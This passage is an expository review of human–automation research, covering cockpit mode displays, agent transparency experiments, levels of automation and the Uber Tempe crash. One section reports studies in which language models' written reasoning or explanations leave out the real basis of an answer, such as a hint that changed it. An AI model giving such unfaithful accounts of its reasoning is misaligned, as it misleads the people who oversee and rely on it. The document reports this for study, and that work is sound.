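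The court criticised several features of the cockpit. The label for open descent was green, although the mode was dangerous so close to the ground. No warning sounded when the engines went to idle. On most earlier airliners the thrust levers moved when the automatic system changed the power, so pilots could see and feel the change, but the A320's levers stayed still. The FAA had accepted this on condition that other cues let crews monitor the power "without the need for exceptional diligence".

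Other parts of the cockpit were quite transparent. The court called the low-speed display excellent, and an arrow on it pointed to the speed the aircraft would reach in ten seconds if nothing changed. The crew could therefore see both the current mode and a speed forecast, but they apparently didn't look at the forecast because they were busy with the mode. It isn't obvious that more information on the screen would have solved that problem.

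The Indian government rejected proposals for extra speed and power warnings because too many warnings would confuse pilots, but it agreed to ask Airbus to change the colour of the open descent label. Airbus was already changing the system so that pilots had to take a second action before turning the altitude knob could change the mode. It also made the computer return to holding the speed whenever the aircraft slowed to the lowest speed a pilot could select. This last change added automation, and it would probably have saved the flight even if neither pilot had noticed anything. An automatic remedy can be better than a clearer display when engineers can describe the fault exactly.

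### What, why and what next

By the 2010s the US Army wanted one soldier to supervise several robots or drones with help from a planning program, and needed to know what to show on the soldier's screen. Billings's principle that the pilot must be informed gives designers little idea of what to display. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) divides the information a display can give into three levels, based on Endsley's definition of situation awareness.

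- **Level 1** covers the program's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- **Level 2** covers its reasons, including the constraints it has taken into account.
- **Level 3** covers what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain the forecast is.

By this standard, the 737 MAX crews who had never heard of MCAS lacked even the first level.

A made-up example shows how the levels differ. An operator needs pictures of a bridge within 15 minutes and has two drones. Drone A is 12 km from the bridge and flies at 60 km/h, so it should arrive in 12 minutes. Drone B is 18 km away on the other side and flies at 80 km/h, so it should arrive in 13.5 minutes. The planning program recommends Drone A, but the operator has just heard on the radio that a 30 km/h wind is blowing straight towards Drone A.

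| Level | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| 1: what | Send Drone A to the bridge through the valley. Battery 80%. Drone B stays in reserve. |
| 2: why | Drone A arrives 1.5 minutes before Drone B. Both meet the deadline. Wind assumed calm, from the 06:00 forecast. |
| 3: what next | Drone A arrives in 12 minutes. Chance of meeting the deadline: 95%. Main uncertainty: wind. |

Against that wind, Drone A covers only 30 km in an hour and needs 24 minutes, so it will miss the deadline. An operator who sees only the first level has little reason to object. The second level shows that the program is relying on an old forecast, and the operator can connect this with the radio message and send Drone B. The third level's note about wind is useful, but its figure of 95% comes from the same old forecast and could lead the operator to dismiss a justified doubt.

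Chen and Procci's team thought operators did not always need all three levels. An operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and the expected result. In this example, showing only those would hide the mistake, which is in the assumptions. Designers cannot know in advance where a mistake will be, so it is hard to decide what to leave out.

The team also set an unusual standard for success, which was that a display should help operators accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones. They did not want transparency to raise trust in general, because operators should trust an unreliable program less once they understand it. Following a wrong recommendation when the operator could have known better is called overreliance, and rejecting a correct one loses the benefit of the automation.

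### Tests with robots and reactors

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model on a task much like the one with the bridge. Participants commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission a program recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Every participant did eight missions with each of three versions of the display, which differed in transparency. In three of every eight missions the program was wrong because it had not allowed for outside information, such as new intelligence or what the commander wanted.

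Someone who accepted every first choice would have been right in 15 of the 24 missions. Participants performed better and found the display easier to use as it became more transparent, without reporting more workload or taking longer to respond. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, in which more transparent displays had improved decisions but made the work slower and harder.

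Participants also trusted the program more when the display was more transparent, although the program was wrong equally often with all three versions. This may have been reasonable, since a program is more useful when you can spot its mistakes. But it may also mean that people trust a program more when they can see its reasons, whether or not the reasons are good. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) covers two further experiments in which trust rose with transparency, except that adding information about uncertainty did not raise it further. We would hope for this result if participants were taking the uncertainty seriously.

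Chen, Barnes and colleagues wrote in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) that performance had consistently improved with transparency across the Army team's studies. Julia Wright, a member of the same team, led an experiment in which more transparency did not always help. Participants supervised a convoy while a program suggested route changes. When the program gave its reasons, participants accepted fewer bad suggestions. But when the display also showed how old the information was, which participants found hard to interpret, they went back to accepting suggestions too readily. One likely explanation is that people who cannot make sense of the evidence follow the recommendation instead.

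These tasks were also designed so that transparency could help. The program lacked information the participant had, so seeing its assumptions could help the participant find the gap. Operators often have no independent information with which to check a program's reasoning, even when it is clearly explained. The Air France 447 crew would have gained little from a display of how the computers compared three airspeeds if the probes had all frozen in the same way.

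Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson have tested transparency with licensed nuclear operators in realistic control-room simulators, a harder test than one with volunteers and a simulated drone. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 papers, cites nuclear research in which operators supervised the automation better when they could see which parts of it were running, how these worked and how they affected one another. Such a display is close to what Norman asked for, because it shows the machine's activity continuously, not only when a decision needs explaining.

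In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir reviewed 17 experiments from safety-critical fields. Overall, when a program was more transparent, people responding to its proposals or supervising it tended to understand the situation better and perform better without a heavier workload. The results varied with the task, the kind of automation and how well the designers had built the extra information into the main display. Seventeen experiments are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

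Wording may also matter. In *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, Daronnat (2022) found that descriptive explanations had a better effect on participants than prescriptive ones. This fits the bridge example, where "wind assumed calm" gives the operator information to use, unlike the instruction "send Drone A".

Reading explanations takes time, even when transparency adds no workload in an experiment. If an operator handles 60 recommendations an hour and spends 15 seconds reading the reasons for each, reading takes a quarter of the hour. This is worthwhile if the program is often wrong in ways the operator can detect, but not if it is wrong once a month. Most operators would probably stop reading the reasons after a few weeks of correct recommendations, a change that an experiment lasting one afternoon cannot show.

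### When the machine writes its own explanation

Designers of these displays had to decide in advance what the program could report. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can generate a fluent explanation for almost any answer. This removes part of the obstacle that Norman described, because the model can comment in ordinary language on a problem that nobody anticipated. The question is whether people use these explanations to catch mistakes.

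In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. Some participants saw only the model's answer, and others also saw an explanation. Those who saw explanations relied on the model more, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave its sources or the explanation contradicted itself.

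Explanations that make people more likely to follow a model's answers, whether right or wrong, can raise both accuracy and overreliance. If a hypothetical model is right in 90 of 100 cases, and explanations raise the share of its answers that people follow from 70% to 80%, people follow nine more correct answers and one more wrong one. That is worthwhile for trivia questions, but it may not be when the wrong answer is a dose of medicine.

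The result agrees with earlier work on other kinds of AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people help from AI systems about as accurate as the people themselves. The help improved their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further and made people more likely to accept the system's advice whether or not it was correct. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI and did not find a significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI performed together.

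In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations do help under some conditions. They ran five studies with 731 people, mostly using mazes for which an AI system suggested the exit. People followed fewer wrong suggestions when the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggestion easy to check. The explanation made little difference when checking it was about as much work as solving the maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it.

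This also helps explain Kim's results. Readers can check an answer against its source, and they can spot a contradiction without checking anything. A fluent explanation gives them neither of these ways to catch an error, and a language model can write one as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

### Whether the explanation is true

The green label at Bangalore was easy to overlook, but it was accurate. The computer that controlled the engines was in open descent mode, and the label came directly from that setting. A language model's explanation is not guaranteed to reflect the process that produced the answer, because the model generates the explanation as further text.

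Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave a small example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced the internal steps by which the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the total while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the units and carrying the one, a valid method taught in schools but not the one it had used.

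Leaving the real reason for an answer out of an explanation matters more when that reason is a bad one. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems more trustworthy than explaining the answer afterwards. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested whether this reasoning is reliable in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1's 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have seen a plausible argument that omitted the hint that had changed the answer.

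The hints in that experiment were easy to use, so the models did not need to write anything down to follow them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, repeated the test in 2025 with hints that a model could use only by working through several steps, and the models almost always wrote those steps down. Written reasoning therefore seems to be better evidence about long calculations, where the model needs the text to reach the answer, than about quick judgements and biases.

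For someone with a legal duty to oversee an AI system, a persuasive explanation is a weak reason to approve its answer. An explanation is more useful if it contains something they can check separately, such as a source, a calculation or an assumption about the wind. The operator in the bridge example needed to know only that the program had used the 06:00 forecast, not whether it had really reasoned in the order shown on the screen. A designer can guarantee that this information is correct by having the display read the forecast directly from the program's inputs instead of asking a language model to describe them.

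## Levels of automation and the dispute over dividing tasks, 1978 to the present

The planning program in the bridge example recommended a drone and waited for the operator to choose. It could instead have sent the drone unless the operator objected, or sent it and reported afterwards. The Fitts list does not cover such arrangements, because it gives each task either to a person or to a machine.

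Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described the possibilities between manual and fully automatic control for remotely controlled underwater robots. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could build a robot to handle an unfamiliar job alone, so people and computers had to share the work. In a system under development at the same MIT laboratory, the operator showed a robot arm where a nut was and pressed a button. The computer then gripped the nut, turned it half a turn, pulled, and repeated this until the nut came off. The operator could take over at any time with the control stick.

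A level of automation is a grade on a scale running from fully manual to fully automatic. Sheridan and Verplank's scale had ten.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow |
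| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if it decides the person should know |
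| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it |

If the operator does nothing, the automation does not act at level 5 but does act at level 6. Billings's suggestion that automation should wait for the pilot's consent corresponds to level 5.

The computer does the same work at levels 7 to 9, and only what it reports to the operator changes. The scale therefore mixes function allocation with transparency, and at the top the machine may work without reporting anything. Engineers don't have to combine the two, since a machine can do a whole job and still report every step. Ben Shneiderman later graded automation and human control on separate scales. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

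### Grading a collision warning

A single number also does not show which part of the work the machine does. A hospital computer might diagnose an illness by itself and leave the treatment to the doctor, or it might carry out the treatment after the doctor makes the diagnosis. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore graded automation separately for four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting.

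Under their procedure, a designer proposes a level of automation for each stage and considers how it would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, skill and tendency to rely too much on the machine. The designer then adjusts the levels according to how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. This is closer to human-centred design than leftover allocation is, because the designer can reject a technically feasible level for its effect on the operator.

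The collision warning system on airliners shows how the grading works.

| Stage | The system | The crew | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sends radio signals to nearby aircraft and plots their positions and heights from the replies | Look outside and listen to the radio | High |
| Analysing it | Calculates how soon the aircraft will be closest and sounds an alert | Look for the other aircraft | High |
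| Deciding | Selects one manoeuvre, such as a climb, and announces it | Follow the instruction or refuse it | Medium (level 4 of the ten) |
| Acting | Does nothing | Fly the manoeuvre by hand | Low |

The medium grade for deciding is misleading because the crew have much less freedom than the equipment alone would suggest. International rules require pilots to follow the instruction unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

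Suppose two airliners at cruising height are approaching each other at a combined 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile every second. The collision-avoidance system sounds its alert about 48 seconds before they would meet, when they are 12 miles apart, and orders a climb or descent at about 35 seconds. The pilot should respond within five seconds. At 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second, one aircraft climbing for the remaining 30 seconds can add at most 750 feet of separation. If a startled pilot takes 15 seconds to respond, the climb can add at most 500 feet.

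Since 2009, Airbus has offered an autopilot that flies the manoeuvre, which raises the grade for acting from low to high and leaves the other grades unchanged. The aircraft responds promptly, and the pilot cannot pull too hard or do the opposite of what was instructed. The crew now checks that the autopilot is moving the aircraft the right way and takes over if it isn't. To do this, they need to know whether the automatic function is active, which they didn't need to know before. If the autopilot is off, they must fly the manoeuvre themselves with half a minute's warning.

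Bainbridge would expect pilots to do this worse for lack of practice. But most pilots seldom receive such an instruction in flight and learn the response in a simulator, so automating it takes away little practice. They would lose much more if the automated task were one they did by hand every day, and the grade alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### The higher the tree

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that had compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level of automation within a stage, or if it automated more or later stages. For each experiment, they ranked the systems from least to most automated and compared that ranking with the ranking of the results.

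They used Kendall's tau to measure how consistently results rose or fell with the level of automation. A tau of +1 means that the result rose with every step up in automation, −1 means that it fell with every step, and 0 means that there was no overall trend.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
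| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved performance while it was working but worsened performance when it failed. Wickens named this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. The result was strong for performance during normal operation, barely statistically significant for awareness, and just short of significance for workload.

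The pattern was strongest in six experiments that compared automation for understanding the situation with automation for choosing an action. Tau in these experiments was +0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggested that people who choose actions themselves understand the situation better, and advised designers who worry about breakdowns to leave operators some part in decisions and actions.

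That advice has become influential, but the figure behind it, −0.90, is weakly supported. It is roughly the average of the results from two experiments, the only ones of the six that measured how people performed by hand after a breakdown. Both came from the Berlin group to which Onnasch and Manzey belonged.

Ranks also cannot show how much performance changed, which a designer needs to know. Suppose a further step in automation saves £100 on every normal day but adds £50,000 to the cost of each breakdown. The step saves money overall if breakdowns are more than 500 days apart. A meta-analysis of ranks can show that the step has a drawback, but not whether the savings outweigh it, because it provides neither figure.

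Onnasch and colleagues found reason to doubt the common advice that a medium level of automation is best, because each increase in automation seemed to add some risk. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* also reports that people and a computer did significantly worse when they shared the task of generating options than when either did it alone.

Later experiments have not consistently found that automation causes more problems when it recommends decisions than when it only helps with information. Monica Tatasciore and colleagues (2020), in *The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation*, had students track vessels from a simulated submarine. One form of automation helped them gather and analyse information, and a stronger form recommended decisions. Late in the task, the automation either disappeared or gave wrong advice. The stronger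 form improved performance and reduced workload, and it did not impair awareness or the return to manual work any more than the weaker form did.

In a collision warning, the automation clearly should choose the manoeuvre for the pilots. Pilots who chose their own might understand the situation better, but if two pilots each climbed or descended at random, they would go the same way half the time. The warning systems on the two aircraft avoid this by exchanging signals, so that one orders a climb and the other a descent.

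### Tasks that change hands during work

Designers can also let the division of tasks change while people work, an approach called dynamic allocation. An air traffic controller might do a task by hand on a quiet morning and give it to the computer during the evening rush. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected drawbacks to designers who fix the type and level of automation in advance.

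An event can trigger the change, as when the approaching ground makes Auto GCAS take over a fighter jet. Other possible triggers are a fall in the operator's performance, a sign of overload in heartbeat or brain activity, and a forecast that the next ten minutes will be busy. Events are the easiest to detect but are weak evidence of how the operator is coping. Poor performance is more direct evidence, but by the time it appears the operator is already in trouble.

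A badly chosen trigger can make a task switch back and forth between person and computer. Suppose the computer takes over a controller's calculations when measured workload passes 70 on some scale and returns them when it falls below 70. The takeover reduces workload to 60, so the computer returns the calculations, workload rises again, and the cycle repeats. Designers can prevent this by having the computer return the calculations only when workload falls below, say, 45.

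Experiments show that temporarily returning an automated task to people can help them monitor the automation later. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy gave people a simulated flying task with automatic engine monitoring. Some participants had to monitor the engines by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the task. After the automation resumed, they caught more of its failures than participants who had not monitored by hand. This supports Bainbridge's proposal for regular periods of manual control, although the benefit was to attention rather than long-term skill.

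Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell (2007) used signals such as brain activity to detect when people controlling simulated drones were overloaded. Helping them at those moments improved performance more than helping at random times. They trained the detector separately for each person, which is practical in a laboratory but harder in a control room with changing shifts.

Researchers call automation adaptive if the machine changes the level of automation and adaptable if the operator does. Adaptable automation respects the operator's authority, but gives an already overloaded person another decision to make. Jürgen Sauer, Chung-Shan Kao and David Wastell (2012) compared the two in a study of 36 people running a simulated process plant. Neither gave clearly better performance. People who controlled the changes themselves managed the plant more actively and felt more confident, while those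 whose automation responded to their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety.

Inagaki accepts that the machine must sometimes decide. If an engine fails just before an aircraft reaches the speed beyond which it can no longer stop on the runway, the pilot may not have time to understand an alarm and act on it. He argues that the automation should then be able to abandon the takeoff by itself. This requires a reliable trigger, because a false one could make the automation brake, as a false stall warning led the Denver crew to do.

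Automatic changes also create a transparency problem, because operators have to know at every moment which tasks are theirs. The pilots in Sarter and Woods's survey were often surprised when a computer changed modes without a command. Dynamic allocation deliberately adds such changes, so it can remove one cause of lost awareness while creating another.

### "Who does what" as the wrong question

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued that the Fitts list, the ten levels and the four stages all rest on the assumption that designers can replace a person with a machine in one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. In practice, they said, the replacement creates new tasks, new things to know and new ways to fail. For example, a pilot who no longer holds the aircraft level has to program, check and interpret the computer that does.

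A designer who assigns each task a level of automation is therefore assessing work that will change once the machine arrives. Using finer levels doesn't solve this. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and automation will get along, and to build machines that act as team players. Operators should be able to see what such a machine is doing and redirect it easily. Its displays should highlight changes, show what is coming, and let people recognise patterns at a glance.

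The critics' premise was less controversial than their tone suggested. Parasuraman and colleagues had already written that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it, so they asked designers to consider the effects on operators. The two sides disagreed about whether anyone can predict those effects from a description of which stages the machine performs.

The mid-air collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002 is a good test case for the dispute over dividing tasks between people and machines. A Russian airliner and a cargo aircraft were converging at the same height. The controller noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the Russian aircraft's collision warning system gave an instruction to climb, while the cargo aircraft's system gave one to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew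 followed their warning system, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board died.

The warning systems on both aircraft had the same grade at every stage, so the grades cannot explain why one crew followed its system's instruction and the other did not. The trouble was in the coordination, because the controller's screen did not show the warning systems' instructions, and the rules and manuals of the time were unclear about whether those or the controller's had priority. A designer asking Dekker and Woods's question would have been more likely to discover this than one filling in a table of stages.

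However, the main remedy answered the question that Dekker and Woods rejected. Regulators made it explicit that pilots must follow the collision warning even if a controller contradicts it, which settles who decides. Some control centres now send the system's instructions to the controller's screen, which is the kind of remedy Dekker and Woods recommended. Alone, it would have been weaker, because the controller would have had only seconds to read the message and withdraw his order.

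Designers can use Dekker and Woods's advice to decide what to put on a display and what controls to provide. The advice doesn't help them decide whether the machine should announce "climb" or merely "traffic", which they have to settle before there is a machine to coordinate with. Dekker and Woods also gave no measure of coordination for comparing two designs. Their question is more useful for checking a proposed division of tasks than as a substitute for dividing them.

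*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) gives narrower, more practical advice, which is that human factors specialists should specify how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, both when it fails and when it works as designed but still contributes to an accident. That would have helped the Bangalore crew, whose computer did what its designers intended. The advice leaves the choice of what to automate to other people, which is a large concession for a field that began with that choice.

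### Do levels predict anything in a real plant?

David Kaber, who had run the 1999 experiment on levels with Endsley, reopened the question. He acknowledged that individual experiments gave conflicting results and that the models often failed to describe operators in complex systems. He still wanted to refine the levels rather than abandon them, partly because they were convenient and partly because designers had nothing better.

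Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that some of Kaber's concerns could be met by simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, thought that Kaber, having conceded so much, should have gone further. They questioned how useful a model could be if it predicted poorly, and mocked the idea that the approach was still in its infancy after 65 years.

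Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used anyone but students. More automation went with better routine performance in one of those four, worse performance in another, and no difference in the other two. Only one measured what happened after a breakdown, and it found no effect. Little was therefore known about experts, and four experiments are far too few to show that experts are unaffected.

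Practitioners had their own reasons to give up on levels. An FAA working group reported in 2013 that several airlines had started with rigidly defined levels for their pilots and then dropped them. Pilots can combine the autopilot, flight director, automatic throttles and navigation computer in many ways, and these combinations cannot be ranked on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, an engineer from Schlumberger said his technical group had examined the levels over five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody said yes. This was only an informal poll, but the people in the room were the designers for whom researchers had intended the levels.

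Jamieson and Skraaning also listed questions that came up when they helped design highly automated nuclear plants and that cannot be resolved by choosing a level of automation. They asked whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with a single system that represents them all, and whether one crew member should communicate with the automation or the whole crew should hear the exchange. These questions about coordination are specific enough for a design team to test.

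In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. The operators checked the plant's pressure relief system either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure. During the check, a valve failed to close. Operators with more automation handled the fault no worse and scored higher on a measure of situation awareness.

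Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment should have made the automation fail. Instead, a valve failed while the computerised procedure kept working, which should have made the fault easier to handle. They also objected that the measure of awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not what those readings currently were. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, and eight crews in each condition might have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators also reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, a result that Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted.

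The objection about the valve is the strongest, but if only a breakdown of the automation itself counts as a failure, the lumberjack effect does not clearly cover many of the accidents that made people worry about automation. MCAS responded to a false reading as its designers had programmed it to. The controller in the invented chemical plant also worked as designed while the liquid overheated. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Jamieson and Skraaning used three aviation incidents to challenge such narrow definitions of failure. In one of the fifteen commentaries that followed, Endsley rejected their case against the lumberjack effect, citing flaws in the method and errors in the concepts.

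Wickens and colleagues concluded that the question remained open for complex workplaces, and that is still the fairest reading of the evidence. A designer has good reason to expect that people will struggle when automation they depend on suddenly stops, but nobody has shown that the level of automation in a particular plant can be used to predict how much they will struggle. A trial with the plant's own operators and a range of faults, including some in which the automation keeps working, would be more informative than any published scale.

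### Is the field itself fading?

In 2024 Joost de Winter, who had earlier defended the Fitts list, and Yke Bauke Eisma extended the criticism of levels of automation to the whole discipline of ergonomics and human factors. They claimed that the discipline was fading because it had failed to keep up with technology, especially AI. The journal *Ergonomics* published ten replies, and de Winter and Eisma responded to them in *Ergonomics and human factors* (2025).

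Most commentators denied that the field was fading, citing its influence on safety and regulation and the growth of professional organisations in China, Latin America and Africa. Others held views closer to those of de Winter and Eisma. Steven Shorrock and his colleague Cebola reported a shortage of specialists in air traffic control and a wide gap between research and practice. Peter Hancock and his co-author thought the field could survive if it strengthened its theories and fended off faster-moving rivals. Guy Walker and his colleague Greening found the original critique too timid, but also thought demand for the field's expertise was rising.

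De Winter and Eisma answered that members and conferences show activity but do not prove influence. They pointed to a leading robotics conference where 9% of the 134 papers had the word "human" in the title, yet hardly any cited human factors research. In a separate survey, human factors scientists and practitioners had rated their field's impact at 4.95 out of 10.

De Winter and Eisma were also unimpressed by regulations. In their account, companies introduce a technology, and researchers point out what went wrong, help to write new rules, and then cite those rules as evidence of their field's importance. This is a fair warning about circular evidence, but they dismiss too much. They want to judge the field by whether it improves design, and a certification rule that keeps a confusing cockpit out of service does that. Someone would still have to show that a given rule has had this effect.

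Their criticism of situation awareness challenges the basis of much research on levels. They accept that measures of awareness predict performance, and cite an average correlation of 0.26, which explains about 7% of the variation. But they say that people's ratings of their own workload or confidence usually predict performance about as well, so the correlation doesn't show that awareness is distinct from them. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies and again found a moderate positive association with performance. This strengthens the evidence for the association but doesn't answer the objection. To do that, researchers would need to show that awareness predicts something that distraction or self-confidence does not.

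De Winter and Eisma want researchers to use large amounts of data and AI instead of such concepts. As a demonstration, they had an AI model rate pictures of nine cockpit instruments from an experiment published in 1949 by Walter Grether, a co-author of the 1951 report. The ratings correlated strongly with how often 176 people had misread the instruments and how quickly they had read them. Nine instruments is a small sample, and the model's training data may have included Grether's well-known results. Having the model rate new displays before anyone had used them would be a much more persuasive test.

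Such a method might help engineers compare displays cheaply. It is less suited to studying the effects Bainbridge described, which appear after operators have watched a machine for months or years and would be hard to infer from a picture of its screen.

Even if the discipline is shrinking, researchers elsewhere still use its ideas. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, who work in engineering and computer science departments, apply levels of automation to AI systems that advise people. They argue that designers often intend to support a person's decision but accidentally automate it. When the system does the analysis the person would otherwise do, the person may become a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less, even while keeping the formal right to decide.

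## Taking the driver out: automated cars since 2009

Most researchers who worry about passive supervisors look for ways to keep them involved. The engineers of Google's self-driving car project, which began in 2009, ran into the same problem and decided to do without a supervisor.

Driving is the strongest case for removing the operator. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, often because a driver was drunk, tired, speeding or distracted. Airlines select and train their pilots and have them fly in pairs, but nearly anyone can get a driving licence. A driver may also have only a second or two to take over from the machine.

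### Six levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. Its scale is clearer than Sheridan and Verplank's about who must watch the road.

| Level | The automation | The person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road and takes over whenever necessary |
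| 3 | Drives under certain conditions | May look away, but must take over when asked |
| 4 | Drives within a limited area or set of conditions, and stops safely if it cannot continue | Has no driving task there |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Has no driving task |

Drivers at Level 2 have to watch a system that rarely fails, which is how the out-of-the-loop problem arises. Improving the system can make their job harder. The driver of a car that needs correcting once every ten miles will stay alert. If the car needs correcting only once every 10,000 miles, the driver sees about one mistake a year and has little reason to expect another today, though a million such cars would still make about a million mistakes a year.

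At Level 3, drivers do not have to watch the road constantly, but they must take over when the system alerts them. This helps only if the alert comes early enough. Mercedes-Benz limited its first Level 3 system to certain motorways and to 60 km/h so that it could give drivers ten seconds' notice.

### Google's test drivers

In the autumn of 2012, Google lent cars running its self-driving software to employees from outside the project for the motorway part of their commute. The project described the test in its monthly report for October 2015. The volunteers promised in writing to pay attention the whole time, and they knew a camera was filming them. They found the commute less tiring, but one of them turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. Google's explanation was that "people trust technology very quickly once they see it works". In 2017 John Krafcik,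 head of the project, by then renamed Waymo, showed reporters videos of test drivers putting on make-up and napping.

Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged. It noted a government study in which some people took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control. A car at 65 mph covers nearly 500 metres in that time. Even a driver who took over quickly might not understand the surrounding traffic. Google therefore gave up on driver assistance and set out to build cars that needed no help from a driver.

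Google used such evidence to justify removing the driver, although people usually cite it as a reason to keep operators busy and informed. Google's reasoning was human-centred in one sense, because it started from what people can and cannot do.

This account comes from Google itself, which never published the test in full and had other reasons for its choice. A driverless car can carry people who cannot drive, and it saves a taxi company the driver's wages. Still, the volunteers had signed a promise and were on camera, so ordinary owners would probably have paid even less attention.

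### The death in Tempe

A company developing a driverless car needs someone to watch it until it works. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's driving software, with one operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

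| Seconds before impact | Events |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle that is not in the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other" again, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
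| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly ahead. Steering around her is no longer possible, and the software holds back from braking for one second |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the software begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also had no provision for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing, although Uber's operators routinely encountered them and trained for them.

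Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. If hard braking could only make the impact less severe, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gently. The operator was supposed to handle the emergency, but the software did not alert her when the delay began.

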